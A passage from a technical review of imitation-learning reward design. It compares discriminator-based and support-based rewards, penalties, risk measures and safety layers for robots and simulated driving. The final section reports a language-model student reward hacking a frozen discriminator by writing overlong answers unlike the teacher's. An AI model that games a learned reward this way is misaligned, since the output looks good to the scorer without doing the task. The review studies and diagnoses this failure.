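4. **Anneal the scale.** The policy starts with the energy for the largest noise level. When its average return has risen by a set percentage, the program moves to the next smaller level. If the return falls by that percentage, the program moves back.

The noise gives the network training data in places where the expert never went. In the cart example, if the expert is always at x = 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the ideal energy is −x²/50, up to a constant. This is 0 at the expert's position, −0.02 at x = 1 and −2 at both −10 and 10. The reward falls on both sides of the expert, so the cart gains nothing by running past it.

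This reward measures closeness to the recordings, so it is right only where closer behaviour is also better. A pose a few centimetres from a recorded step might lead to a fall, while a safe way of sitting down might be far from every recording of walking. Freezing the network also removes the correction that co-training provides.

Diwan and colleagues illustrated the difference between NEAR and AMP in a two-dimensional task where the expert reached a goal by going through an L-shaped maze instead of straight to it. At several points in training, they plotted the reward each method gave for moving from one position in the maze to every reachable next position. NEAR's reward was smooth and did not change, while AMP's was uneven and shifted as the discriminator lowered its scores wherever the policy currently went.

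The plots show smoothness and stability, but the maze has no true reward to check the learned ones against. Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring correctness by comparing learned and true rewards as policies changed, but their test too covered only behaviour that the policies produced during training.

### Where the adversarial method does as well or better

Neither method was consistently better on humanoid motions. The table gives the average pose error in metres (lower is better) and a measure of movement smoothness (closer to the expert's value is better). Each figure is an average over five training runs.

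| Motion (recordings) | Pose error: NEAR | Pose error: AMP | Smoothness: NEAR | Smoothness: AMP | Smoothness: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
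| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

AMP had the lower pose error on four motions, and NEAR matched the expert's smoothness more closely on four. AMP's advantage in pose error was largest on the two motions with a single recording. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of expert movements, which is hard with so little data, while AMP only has to tell two sets of movements apart.

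With an added task reward, NEAR earned a higher task return than AMP when the humanoid had to walk or run to a target. AMP earned slightly more when the humanoid also had to punch the target, although NEAR's results on that task varied widely between runs.

AMP used a gradient penalty in these experiments, so the comparison is between two smoothed rewards. Diwan and colleagues started each policy from several thousand poses but computed these measures from only the 20 trajectories with the highest reward, so a policy that often fell over could still score well.

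### The edge of the noised region

Diwan and colleagues proved that the energy function is smooth within the region that the noisy samples cover. The network has no training data outside that region, so it must extrapolate there, as a discriminator does. They therefore set the largest noise level high enough that the noisy samples would cover anything an untrained policy would do, assuming that the policy would not later become much worse. A policy that finds an extreme movement outside the region would break that assumption.

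Each smaller noise level covers a smaller region, and the reward often dropped when the program switched levels late in training. Diwan and colleagues attribute the drops to movements that fall outside the new region, where the new energy function is poorly defined. But the drops could have a simpler cause, because one network serves every level and the program divides its output by the noise level, σ. Switching levels therefore multiplies every movement's energy by the same factor, about 1.17, without changing which movements score higher. If the energies are negative, this alone would lower the return.

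Annealing made little difference to walking and running. On the crane pose, it reduced the average pose error from 1.38 to 0.94, though results without it varied greatly between runs. Diwan and colleagues suggest softening the switches by using the new energy function only for movements inside its region and keeping the old one for the rest. This would require a way to check whether the new function is reliable for each movement.

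## Paying only for behaviour the demonstrations support

A support estimator is one way to check whether a learned reward is reliable for a given movement. It learns from the demonstrations which state-action pairs the expert might produce, then scores how well any other pair fits them. Some designers use this score as the whole reward, and others use it to correct a discriminator's reward.

### A reward from a random network

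Suppose an expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the policy has only a few actions to choose from. A reward of 1 for the expert's pairs and 0 for all others would then be enough to teach the policy to copy the expert exactly. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, started from this thought experiment. With continuous actions, a policy would almost never find the right action by chance, so they wanted a reward that falls gradually as behaviour moves away from the expert's. Their method, RED, has four steps:

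1. Create a neural network with random weights and freeze it. This target network turns every state-action pair into a list of meaningless numbers.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to output the same numbers, using only the expert's pairs.
3. For any pair, measure the squared distance L(s,a) between the two networks' outputs.
4. Train the policy with the reward r(s,a) = exp(−σ · L(s,a)).

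The constant σ sets how fast the reward falls, and Wang and colleagues choose it so that most demonstrations get a reward close to 1. The reward is 0.95 for a pair with σL = 0.05 and 0.05 for a pair with σL = 3.

Training pushes the two networks' outputs to match only on the data. Elsewhere, the outputs usually differ because the networks started from different random weights, so the reward is usually low. A discriminator doesn't have this tendency to give low rewards away from the data.

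RED works only if the predictor generalizes to good behaviour missing from the recordings, but not to bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error can be zero outside the expert's support. They therefore compare many random outputs at once, because a bad state-action pair is less likely to match on all of them. They also note that a powerful enough optimizer could reproduce the target network perfectly, making the reward 1 everywhere. Ordinary gradient training did not do this in their experiments.

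RED could give full reward far from the demonstrations, as the cart example shows. Suppose the expert's recordings are at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, the target is the line 3x + 1, and the predictor must also be a straight line. Only one line matches the target at both points, so the trained predictor equals the target everywhere and the cart receives the full reward at x = −10. A more flexible predictor could differ from the target at −10, but the training loss does not require it to. RED's reward is frozen, so visits to −10 would not correct it.

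### How well RED worked

In the experiment closest to a safety test, a person drove once down a simulated straight track with obstacles in its three lanes. Every method started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. The cloned policy drove an average distance of 1,033 before a collision, out of the 7,485 needed to complete the track. Training with RED's reward raised the average to 4,825, while GAIL lowered it to 795. Wang and colleagues observed that GAIL's car often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after a discriminator update.

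They also examined RED's reward in collisions and near-collisions, which the demonstration did not contain, and found that it was close to zero. This is more direct evidence of how the reward behaves away from the data than a policy's return is, although they show only a few such scenes. RED's car also received an extra penalty for ending an episode far from the estimated support, which may account for part of its lead.

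On simulated robots with four full demonstrations, RED did about as well as GAIL or better on four of five tasks, and its results varied less. The exception was HalfCheetah, where RED scored 3,072 and GAIL scored 4,516. On HalfCheetah and Ant, RED had to start from a policy already trained by cloning, whereas GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GAIL's changing reward encourages more exploration.

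### Multiplying the support score by the discriminator's

RED did much worse when the same team kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, responded by combining it with GAIL. Their method, SAIL, uses the reward

r(s,a) = exp(−σ · L(s,a)) · D(s,a)

where D is the discriminator's output.

The reward is the product of the discriminator's score and a support score, so a low value for either one lowers it. If the discriminator wrongly gives an unfamiliar pair 0.95 but the pair's support score is 0.02, the reward is 0.019. Adding the scores would give 0.97, and Wang and colleagues found that a sum performed noticeably worse. The product is still too high when both scores are wrongly high.

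The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, using the best of five trained policies for each method.

| Reward | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 1,057 | 0 | 2,373 | 1,006 | 6,012 |
| GAIL, −log(1 − D) | 3,827 | 4,605 | 5,295 | 1,013 | 8,781 |
| GAIL, D | 3,811 | 4,510 | 5,388 | 3,413 | 10,133 |
| SAIL, support score × D | 3,812 | 4,632 | 5,439 | 4,176 | 10,590 |
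| Expert | 3,778 | 4,160 | 5,506 | 4,821 | 10,413 |

On Ant, most of the improvement over GAIL comes from using the bounded reward D, and the support score adds less. The Humanoid result matters more for safety. With D alone, the policy usually ran well but occasionally crashed, which lowered its average. With the support score, it ran well in all 50 episodes. That is a small sample, though, and a policy that crashes in 5% of episodes has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 without a crash.

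The support score also reduced survival bias. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land between two flags. When Wang and colleagues let every episode run to the time limit, GAIL's craft sometimes hovered over the goal to collect more reward. GAIL's average return was 170, compared with 257 for SAIL and 254 for the human demonstrator. During training, however, SAIL's policies also alternated between landing and hovering. Some bias remains because SAIL's reward is never negative.

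### Bringing the policy's behaviour back in

RED's reward may be so close to zero everywhere an untrained policy goes that it provides no learning signal. Two later methods keep the random target but also use the policy's own behaviour.

Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, train one predictor on the expert's behaviour and another on the policy's. Both work inside a world model, a network that compresses observations and predicts how they will change. If e_E and e_π are the two predictors' errors, the reward in their experiments is proportional to

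−0.8 · e_E + 0.2 · e_π

The errors include a correction for how often each pair has occurred. Suppose an error is 0 for familiar behaviour and 1 for unfamiliar behaviour. Expert behaviour that the policy has not tried gets a reward of 0.2, a mistake that the policy has often made gets −0.8, and behaviour that neither has produced gets −0.6. The reward is therefore higher for the expert's behaviour than for anything the expert has not done, but it is also higher for an untried mistake than for a familiar one. This helps a simulated robot explore, but could be harmful on a physical one.

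On six simulated manipulation tasks with 100 demonstrations each, the method succeeded in 81 to 99% of episodes. IQ-MPC, an adversarial method that also uses a world model, succeeded in 12 to 79%. Li and colleagues attribute IQ-MPC's failures to a discriminator that separated the expert from the policy too easily, even with a gradient penalty. The two methods performed about equally well on three of six other control tasks, mostly locomotion.

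Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, use a single predictor. They train it to match the random target on expert data and to move away from the target on the policy's data:

minimise: E_expert[h] − E_policy[h]

Here h is the mismatch between the two networks, and the reward is exp(−h). If the policy reaches a bad region where the networks happen to agree, its visits raise h and lower the reward. RED lacks this correction. A state-action pair that neither the expert nor the policy visits still contributes nothing to the objective. The networks' random starting weights tend to keep the reward low for such pairs but don't guarantee it.

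Blondé and colleagues limit the predictor's slope with spectral normalization and use no gradient penalty. Their method reached expert performance across their main benchmark tasks and learned to control a humanoid from as few as 20 recorded transitions.

The mismatch between random networks is not always a reliable sign of unfamiliarity. Blondé and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which it failed as a penalty for unfamiliar actions in continuous control. In 2023, other researchers got good results by having the networks process states and actions separately before combining them. How well the mismatch works therefore depends partly on the networks' architecture, as does how a discriminator extrapolates.

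### Subtracting a penalty

Another option is to keep a reward and subtract something where data are scarce:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a)

Here u is the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Designers can measure u by the disagreement within an ensemble, as is common for language-model reward models, or by distance from the data.

In the cart example, GAIL's reward was 2.1 at the expert's position and 42 at x = −10. Suppose we subtract a penalty of λu from the reward, where u is the distance from the expert. With λ = 3, the reward at −10 is still 12, so the cart runs away. With λ = 4, that reward falls to 2.0, just below the expert's. But a discriminator with twice the slope fits the same data and gives a reward of 84 at −10, which λ = 4 would reduce only to 44. The penalty has to grow faster than the error in the learned reward, and we can't tell from the data how fast that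 error grows.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) applies such a penalty in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. The reward is already known, so the penalty does not have to correct a discriminator's errors. For each recorded state-action pair, the program computes the average distance to the ten nearest pairs. The 30% of pairs in the densest regions keep their full reward, and the rest lose an amount that grows with this distance.

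The program calculates all the penalties before training and adds them to IQL, an offline algorithm that never evaluates actions outside the dataset, so the penalties apply only to recorded pairs. The method discourages behaviour that is rare in the data but does not directly lower the reward for behaviour that is missing from it.

On a Hopper dataset of mixed quality, the penalty raised the average score from 80 to 99, where 100 is an expert's score, and made results much more consistent across five training runs. It made no clear difference on HalfCheetah or Walker2d.

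Wanjari also trained a policy to recommend drug and fluid doses from hospital records of patients with sepsis. With the penalty, its agreement with the clinicians rose from 75% to 86% in the last few steps of treatment but fell from 69% to 64% overall. By the algorithm's own estimates, its choices were slightly better than the clinicians'. This is not evidence of safer treatment, because no patient received the recommended doses and the estimates come from the same kind of value function that the penalty is meant to constrain.

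Wanjari proves that a large enough penalty makes the estimated value of an action a lower bound on its true value. The proof subtracts λ times the distance to the nearest recorded pair and requires

λ ≥ L̂ + L* + ε/d

where L̂ and L* limit how steeply the estimated and true values can change, ε is the largest error on the recorded data, and d is the smallest distance from the data at which the bound has to hold. As d approaches zero, the required λ grows without limit unless ε is zero. Wanjari justifies the limit on the true value's slope by the structure of neural networks, but the true value does not come from a network. If a slightly longer step makes a robot fall, it can change very steeply.

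### Capping the value of unfamiliar states

Errors in the value function can mislead a policy even when the reward is correct. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) studies this in example-based control, where a robot receives only pictures or measurements of finished tasks. In the main experiments, examples of success get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, so there is no discriminator.

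No state should be worth more than a finished task. They therefore add a term to the value function's loss:

λ · E[max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)²]

Q is the estimated value at a state the robot has visited, Q_max is the average estimated value of the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest return the reward allows. The term is zero when Q is between Q_min and Q_max.

Without this penalty, simulated robot arms learned inflated values for odd states, such as gripping two blocks at once or almost inserting the wrong block. The policies then went to those states instead of finishing the task. With the penalty, the values stayed below those of successful states and the arms learned the tasks. Changing λ from 10 to 1 or 100 made no difference. Conservative Q-Learning, a standard method that lowers the value of unfamiliar actions, never succeeded in the same comparison. Ablett and colleagues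 suspect it failed because it does not limit how large the values can get.

The complete method, which also had the robot practise simpler tasks, taught a physical arm to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. On simulated tasks with other robots, the value penalty made little difference.

The cap removes only impossible values. With a discount factor of 0.99, a finished task is worth 100 and a state ten steps from finishing is worth about 90. An unfamiliar dead end could have an estimated value of 95 without triggering the penalty, and the policy would prefer it to the state ten steps from finishing.

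### Conservative rewards without new trials

Some developers cannot let a policy practise at all, because it would be treating patients or controlling expensive machinery. For this setting, *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns a reward from expert recordings and a larger set of lower-quality ones. The paper uses the term "reward extrapolation error" for cases where a learned reward misguides the policy outside the data.

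Their program first learns a model of the environment from the recordings. It then runs the policy inside this model and updates the reward r to minimise

Z · E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_data[β · r] + Z · ψ(r)

The first term lowers the reward for whatever the policy does in the model. The second raises it for the expert's behaviour, and the third raises it for all recorded behaviour, weighting each pair by β. Z is 1 plus the average β, which balances the two sides, and ψ is a regularizer. If β is zero everywhere, the method becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inside the model. If β is positive, even mediocre recorded behaviour gains some reward, which draws the policy towards places with data.

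A fall in the learned model can serve as a negative example, so the robot does not have to fall to provide one. Yue and colleagues report large gains over earlier offline methods on simulated robots, especially with small datasets.

The approach depends on an accurate model. Yue and colleagues bound the gap between the expert's and the policy's average reward per step by three terms: the model's error, the mismatch between the policy and the recorded expert, and the mismatch between the recordings and the expert's true behaviour. The model's error is multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 when γ is 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 2, so an average model error of just over 0.01 makes the bound uninformative.

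### Recovering from a mistake

Unfamiliar behaviour can be safe. Recordings of a careful driver may contain no example of steering back from the hard shoulder. If a policy drifts onto the shoulder, steering back is as unfamiliar as carrying on, and a strict penalty on unfamiliar behaviour could prevent the policy from steering back to safety.

In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) raise this objection to an earlier method, which scores a whole trajectory by estimating the probability that each step is safe and multiplying the results. If 99 steps score 1 and one scores 0.01, the whole trajectory scores 0.01, whatever the agent does after its mistake.

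Penalizing individual steps leaves room for recovery. Suppose each familiar step earns 1, each unfamiliar step earns −1, and a car needs three unfamiliar steps to get back on the road. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and staying on the road has a return of about 94, while staying off the road has a return of −100. The reward therefore strongly favours going back, but it also favours doing so as quickly as possible, even if a sharp swerve is more dangerous than a gradual return.

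Papadopoulos and Vouros build their method, SafeQIL, on this idea. The agent knows the task's reward but not the safety rules, which it must infer from human demonstrations that don't violate them. A discriminator estimates the probability φ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The agent learns mainly from the task reward in familiar states and mainly from a penalty, log φ, in unfamiliar ones. An action that leads back to familiar states still gets a high value, because its value includes later rewards.

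A further term discourages high values in unfamiliar states. It matches each one to a demonstrated state and penalizes any value above the estimate for that state. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, although the text describes it as the closest.)

SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks with 40 demonstrations each. The table gives the average cost of safety violations, where lower is better, with the task reward in brackets. VICRL infers the safety rules explicitly, and SAC maximizes only the task reward.

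| Method | Reach goals | Circle | Press buttons | Push object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 34 (5.3) | 29 (27.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 57 (−0.6) |
| GAIL | 45 (7.2) | 34 (11.9) | 98 (0.1) | 88 (0.8) |
| VICRL | 63 (21.9) | 5 (26.3) | 35 (−14.1) | 56 (−9.1) |
| SAC | 49 (27.5) | 392 (58.8) | 299 (19.5) | 245 (1.5) |
| Human | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL had far fewer violations than SAC on three tasks and somewhat fewer on the first. Its average cost was lower than GAIL's on every task, but on three of them the difference was smaller than the spread between GAIL's three training runs. SafeQIL's reward was negative on the button and pushing tasks, which means it achieved much of its safety by sacrificing task performance. The human demonstrators did all four tasks without a violation.

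The evidence for the cap on values is weaker. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the first task, the average cost fell from 34 to 29, though it varied more between runs. The method is also designed to encourage agents to return to safety after a mistake, and total costs don't show how often they did.

SafeQIL also relies on its discriminator to recognize unfamiliar states. If φ is wrongly close to 1 in a dangerous state the agent has not yet visited, the penalty and the cap nearly disappear there, and the agent follows the task reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros list such errors among the method's limitations.

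## Rare severe failures in locomotion and driving

An agent can do well on average and still occasionally fail badly, like the humanoid that Wang and colleagues trained with the reward D alone. If a robot works near people, its worst runs matter more than its average performance. A few researchers have measured these worst runs directly.

### Measuring the worst runs

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) compared the total true reward that GAIL's agents and the expert earned in each run. On several simulated robots, the agents had runs with very low totals more often than the expert did, which gave their distribution of totals a heavier lower tail.

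To measure the tail, they used conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst runs, here the worst 10%. Suppose robot A has a cost of 10 in each of 100 runs. Robot B has a cost of 5 in 95 runs and 105 in the other five, when it falls. Both average 10 overall, but the ten worst runs average 10 for A and 55 for B. A simpler measure, value at risk, is the cost that 90% of runs do not exceed. For B it is 5, which does not reflect the falls.

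CVaR can also be written as a minimum:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

where C is the cost of a run and α is 0.9. For robot B the minimum is at ν = 5, which gives 5 + (0.05 × 100)/0.1 = 55. In this form, a program can adjust ν by gradient descent while it trains the policy.

Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL) adds λ times this quantity to GAIL's objective, with λ between 0.25 and 0.75. The true cost is unknown during training, so C is the discounted sum of the costs the discriminator assigns. RAIL therefore gives extra weight to the runs the discriminator scores worst.

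The table gives the average true return in the worst 10% of runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's worst runs were worse than the expert's on four of the five tasks, and RAIL's were better than GAIL's on all five. But each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst 10% is only five runs, and a single fall can change the figure a lot. The expert also had bad runs on the humanoid task, where about 90% of its runs earned 9,840 or more and the rest averaged less than half of that.

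In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same public GAIL code but did not see such poor tails. They were not surprised, because these simulated tasks are deterministic and the only randomness comes from the policy's choices. They added noise to four tasks, trained with ten random seeds, and this time measured the worst 30% of runs.

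GAIL can have a heavy tail of bad runs even when its average return is good, but it does not have one on every task. On Hopper, its worst runs scored 12% lower than the expert's worst runs, and its average return was 11% lower. On Walker, the gaps were 17% and 14%. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the noise changed the force on the cart, GAIL's average return was again 11% below the expert's, but its worst runs scored 63% lower than the expert's worst runs (109 against 294).

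### What could cause a heavy tail

GAIL's objective could produce a heavy tail of failures even with an ideal discriminator, so the tail does not prove that the discriminator rewarded them. Suppose a policy copies the expert perfectly in 99 runs and crashes in the hundredth. GAIL's reward is never negative, so even if D is 0 throughout the bad run, the policy loses only about 1% of its average return, which is a weak training signal for removing the crash.

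Lacotte and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the policy's occupancy measure is within a distance δ of the expert's, the worst-case gap between their CVaRs is still at least δ/α, where α is now the fraction of runs that count as the worst. For the worst 10%, that is ten times δ. (The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other.)

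Having too few demonstrations may also cause these failures, because a few good runs may never show how the expert recovers from a stumble. Santara and colleagues used a fixed number of demonstrations for each task, ranging from 18 to 240 across tasks, so their study cannot show whether more would have helped.

The policy may also have been poorly optimized. Lacotte and colleagues first averaged their CartPole results over the last 100 policies of each training run. When they kept only the ten best, GAIL's return in the worst 30% of runs rose from 109 to 258. Picking the best policies explains part of this rise, but policies from the same training run clearly differed greatly in how badly they could fail. They all had the same demonstrations, so a shortage of data cannot explain these differences, but the discriminator's errors might, because it was changing too.

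RAIL's success hints that the discriminator scored the failures poorly, because RAIL focuses on improving the runs that score lowest. This evidence is weak on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, where a fall ends the episode and a short run collects little of GAIL's positive reward, however the discriminator scores the fall itself. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, every run has the same length and RAIL still improved the worst ones, which suggests that the discriminator did score bad runs lower on those two tasks. Lacotte and colleagues think that one of RAIL's gradient formulas is wrong, which makes it harder to say why the method worked.

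To find out why the agents failed, a researcher could save the discriminator, collect the runs that ended in a fall, and plot the learned reward at each step alongside the reward on successful runs. If the reward rises as the robot starts to fall, the discriminator is rewarding the failure. If the reward drops and the policy falls anyway, the cause is more likely the objective or the optimization. Training again with more demonstrations would test the remaining explanation, that there were too few of them. Santara and colleagues reported none of these measurements, so their study doesn't show why GAIL's agents failed so badly.

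### How a discriminator scores collisions

Research on simulated traffic comes closer to this measurement. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that their discriminator gave very low scores to moments when a car left the road or collided. Their policy starts from behavioural cloning, which often leads to collisions and off-road driving, so the discriminator was probably trained on many such events as negative examples. The result is therefore reassuring about familiar kinds of accident, but it is weaker evidence of how the discriminator would score an accident unlike any the policy has had.

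Their main concern is the opposite error, in which good driving gets a low score. Suppose one car drives well while two cars near it collide. An ordinary discriminator takes the whole scene as input, and recordings of human drivers rarely contain such a collision, so it gives the good driver a low score. The number of interactions among neighbours grows roughly with the square of the number of neighbours, so the reward becomes noisier in dense traffic.

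Guo and colleagues therefore score how well a car's path fits the road, and separately how well it fits the path of each neighbour. The discriminator gets no information about how the neighbours interact with one another. Training became more stable, and the simulated traffic was the most realistic on a 2025 benchmark built from Waymo's driving data.

### Explicit penalties

Nobody needs a discriminator to know that a collision is bad. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, added penalties to a version of GAIL in which one policy drove 100 cars at once on a simulated stretch of Highway 101 in California. (They call this Reward Augmented Imitation Learning, which confusingly also shortens to RAIL.) The penalty at each step was:

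- R for a collision,
- R for being at least 0.1 metres off the road,
- R/2 for braking at 3 m/s² or more.

If several penalties applied, only the largest counted. The best value of R was 2,000. In a smoother version, with R = 1,000, the off-road penalty started half a metre before the edge of the road and the braking penalty at 2 m/s², so the policy received a penalty before it left the road or braked too hard.

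Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that if human drivers never do what is penalized, the penalties do not change the ideal solution. The proof makes the same kind of idealized assumptions about training as the convergence proof for GANs. In the simulator, cars trained with penalties collided, left the road and braked hard less often. They also changed lanes and spaced themselves more like human drivers, although no penalty covered either behavior.

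Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues' longer study, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), found that even without penalties, drivers trained with GAIL collided and left the road less often than drivers trained by behavioral cloning. A rule-based driver that should never collide had about the same collision rate as the best GAIL driver. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that it collided because the other cars could not fully react to it. Some collisions in such a simulator may therefore be unrelated to the learned reward.

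Both papers chart the collision and off-road rates without printing the numbers. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, give numbers for a similar comparison, using about 1,500 recorded drives on another highway. They tried a simple policy that draws actions from a bell curve and a more flexible one that can represent several distinct choices. With the simple policy, 13% of drives without penalties ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 22% of drives with penalties. With the flexible policy, the rate was 11% either way.

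Geiger and Straehle suggest that their small dataset may explain the high rate with penalties. Whatever the reason, a correct penalty did not ensure a safe policy. The penalty applies only when the policy makes the mistake, and the policy still has to learn to avoid repeating it.

### Allowing only verified actions

Geiger and Straehle's own method puts a safety layer between the policy and the car. The policy proposes a forward or sideways acceleration. The layer leaves the proposal unchanged if it is in a verified safe set, and otherwise replaces it with a nearby action from that set.

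An action is safe if the car will still have at least one way to avoid leaving the road or hitting anything, whatever the other drivers do. The program finds such actions in four steps:

1. Divide the possible actions into a grid of small boxes.
2. For the action at the centre of each box, simulate a few fallback manoeuvres, such as an emergency brake or a swerve.
3. Work out everywhere the other cars could be at each moment, given limits on their speed and acceleration, and find the smallest gap that the best manoeuvre would leave.
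4. Accept the whole box if no action inside it could close that gap.

Step 4 relies on a limit on how much the gap can change as the action changes. If the gap is 3 metres at the centre and can shrink by at most 2 metres per unit of change in the action, every action within 1.5 units of the centre is safe. If no box passes, the car carries out the last fallback manoeuvre that the program verified. A car that starts with a safe action therefore stays safe for the whole drive, as long as the assumptions about the other cars hold.

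A developer could train with ordinary GAIL and add the layer afterwards, which needs much less computation. Geiger and Straehle illustrate the drawback with a car that should follow another at a constant distance. At each step, the policy has a small chance of getting too close. It has learned to recover only by passing through an unsafe state. When the layer prevents this, the car has to move onto the hard shoulder. The policy never went there in training, so it has not learned how to get back, and the car stays there for the rest of the drive.

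If the chance of getting too close is 0.1% per step, the car spends about 5 of its first 100 steps stuck on the shoulder, and about 19 of its first 200. Doubling the length of the drive makes the error almost four times as large. Geiger and Straehle proved that this growth with the square of the number of steps, T, is the worst case, apart from constants. If the layer is part of training, the total error is at most

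2 · ε · T · c_max

where ε is the distance between how often the policy and the expert visit each state-action pair, and c_max is the largest cost of a single step. This bound grows only linearly with T, but it assumes that training with the layer succeeds in making ε small.

A layer added after training can thus push a policy into situations it did not encounter in training, such as driving on the hard shoulder. If the layer is present during training, the policy visits the hard shoulder and can learn to leave it.

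On the recorded highway drives, the layer eliminated crashes and off-road driving for both kinds of policy, but imitation became less accurate. The flexible policy's average position error over four seconds rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Adding the layer only after training also gave zero crashes, with an error of 0.59, so in practice training with the layer was only slightly better than adding it afterward.

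The test was easier than real traffic. The other cars replayed their recorded paths, the simulation removed them once they were behind the policy's car, and Geiger and Straehle left out drives that began in an unsafe state. The grid is practical only when an action consists of a few numbers, so it would not suit a humanoid with 17 joint controls. The layer stops the policy from acting on the learned reward's errors in ways that would cause a crash, but it does not correct the reward itself.

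### Adversarial rewards in recent driving systems

Improving the discriminator can make a simulated driver less careful. Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that a stronger discriminator recognizes simulated driving more easily and gives it lower rewards. With AIRL's logit reward, this increases termination bias, which weakens the incentive to avoid collisions. An earlier method added a constant of 5 to every reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead recalculate the constant each training round to keep the average reward at a chosen target as the discriminator improves.

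*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared AIRL with three alternatives, using the same policy network for each. The first was behavioural cloning. The second combined cloning with simple safety rewards, following *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), in which the penalties start when a car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. The third was the paper's own method, which rewards a car for staying close to the recorded driver's position and speed.

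They tested all four on Highway-env, a small highway simulator, and on nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of real city driving. The nuPlan scores in the table are from tests in which the other cars react. Higher scores are better.

| Training method | Highway-env: episodes that ended early | nuPlan: overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 49% | 32 |
| AIRL | 9% | 59 |
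| Cloning with safety rewards | 20% | 78 |
| Closeness to the recorded drive | 7% | 87 |

On the small simulator, AIRL did about as well as the best method, given the variation between three training runs, but it fell far behind on nuPlan. Canevaro and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, which persisted despite a gradient penalty and label smoothing.

Their own reward mostly doesn't have to score unfamiliar situations, because the episode ends with a fixed penalty if the car leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the recorded path. This requires a recorded drive for every training scene. The other cars also have to replay their recorded movements, because if they reacted to the policy's car, the recorded path might no longer be the right one to follow.

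## Frozen and co-trained discriminators in language-model training

A discriminator can correct its scores for a region it rates too highly only if it keeps training after the policy has gone there. In control tasks, Luo and colleagues trained new policies on GAIL's finished discriminator, and these policies never matched the expert. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison in language models, training a student against a frozen discriminator and against one that kept learning.

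### The same task with two discriminators

Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), came out of Microsoft Research in November 2025. It has three stages:

1. Collect the teacher's answers to 200,000 prompts.
2. Warm up both networks with one pass through these data. The student learns to predict the teacher's text, and the discriminator starts training with its pairwise loss, which pushes the teacher's score above the student's.
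3. For two more passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt and the discriminator scores them. The student then becomes more likely to write the high-scoring ones, while the discriminator trains on the same answers.

Without the discriminator warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test, compared with 50.8 for the full method and 49.2 for supervised training alone.

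For the comparison, Ye and colleagues gave another student the same supervised warm-up, then paused its training. They trained a discriminator on this student's answers for two passes, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) that no longer resembled the teacher's. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test, and the program cut off anything beyond 1,536. With the co-trained discriminator, training remained stable throughout a run of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

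### Why the answers grew

The frozen discriminator was trained on the teacher's answers and those of a student that closely imitated the teacher. Answers from students with only supervised training averaged about 320 tokens, so answers of 1,300 tokens were probably very rare in both sets. The discriminator had to extrapolate to score answers that long. It scored them too high, and the student learned to produce them.

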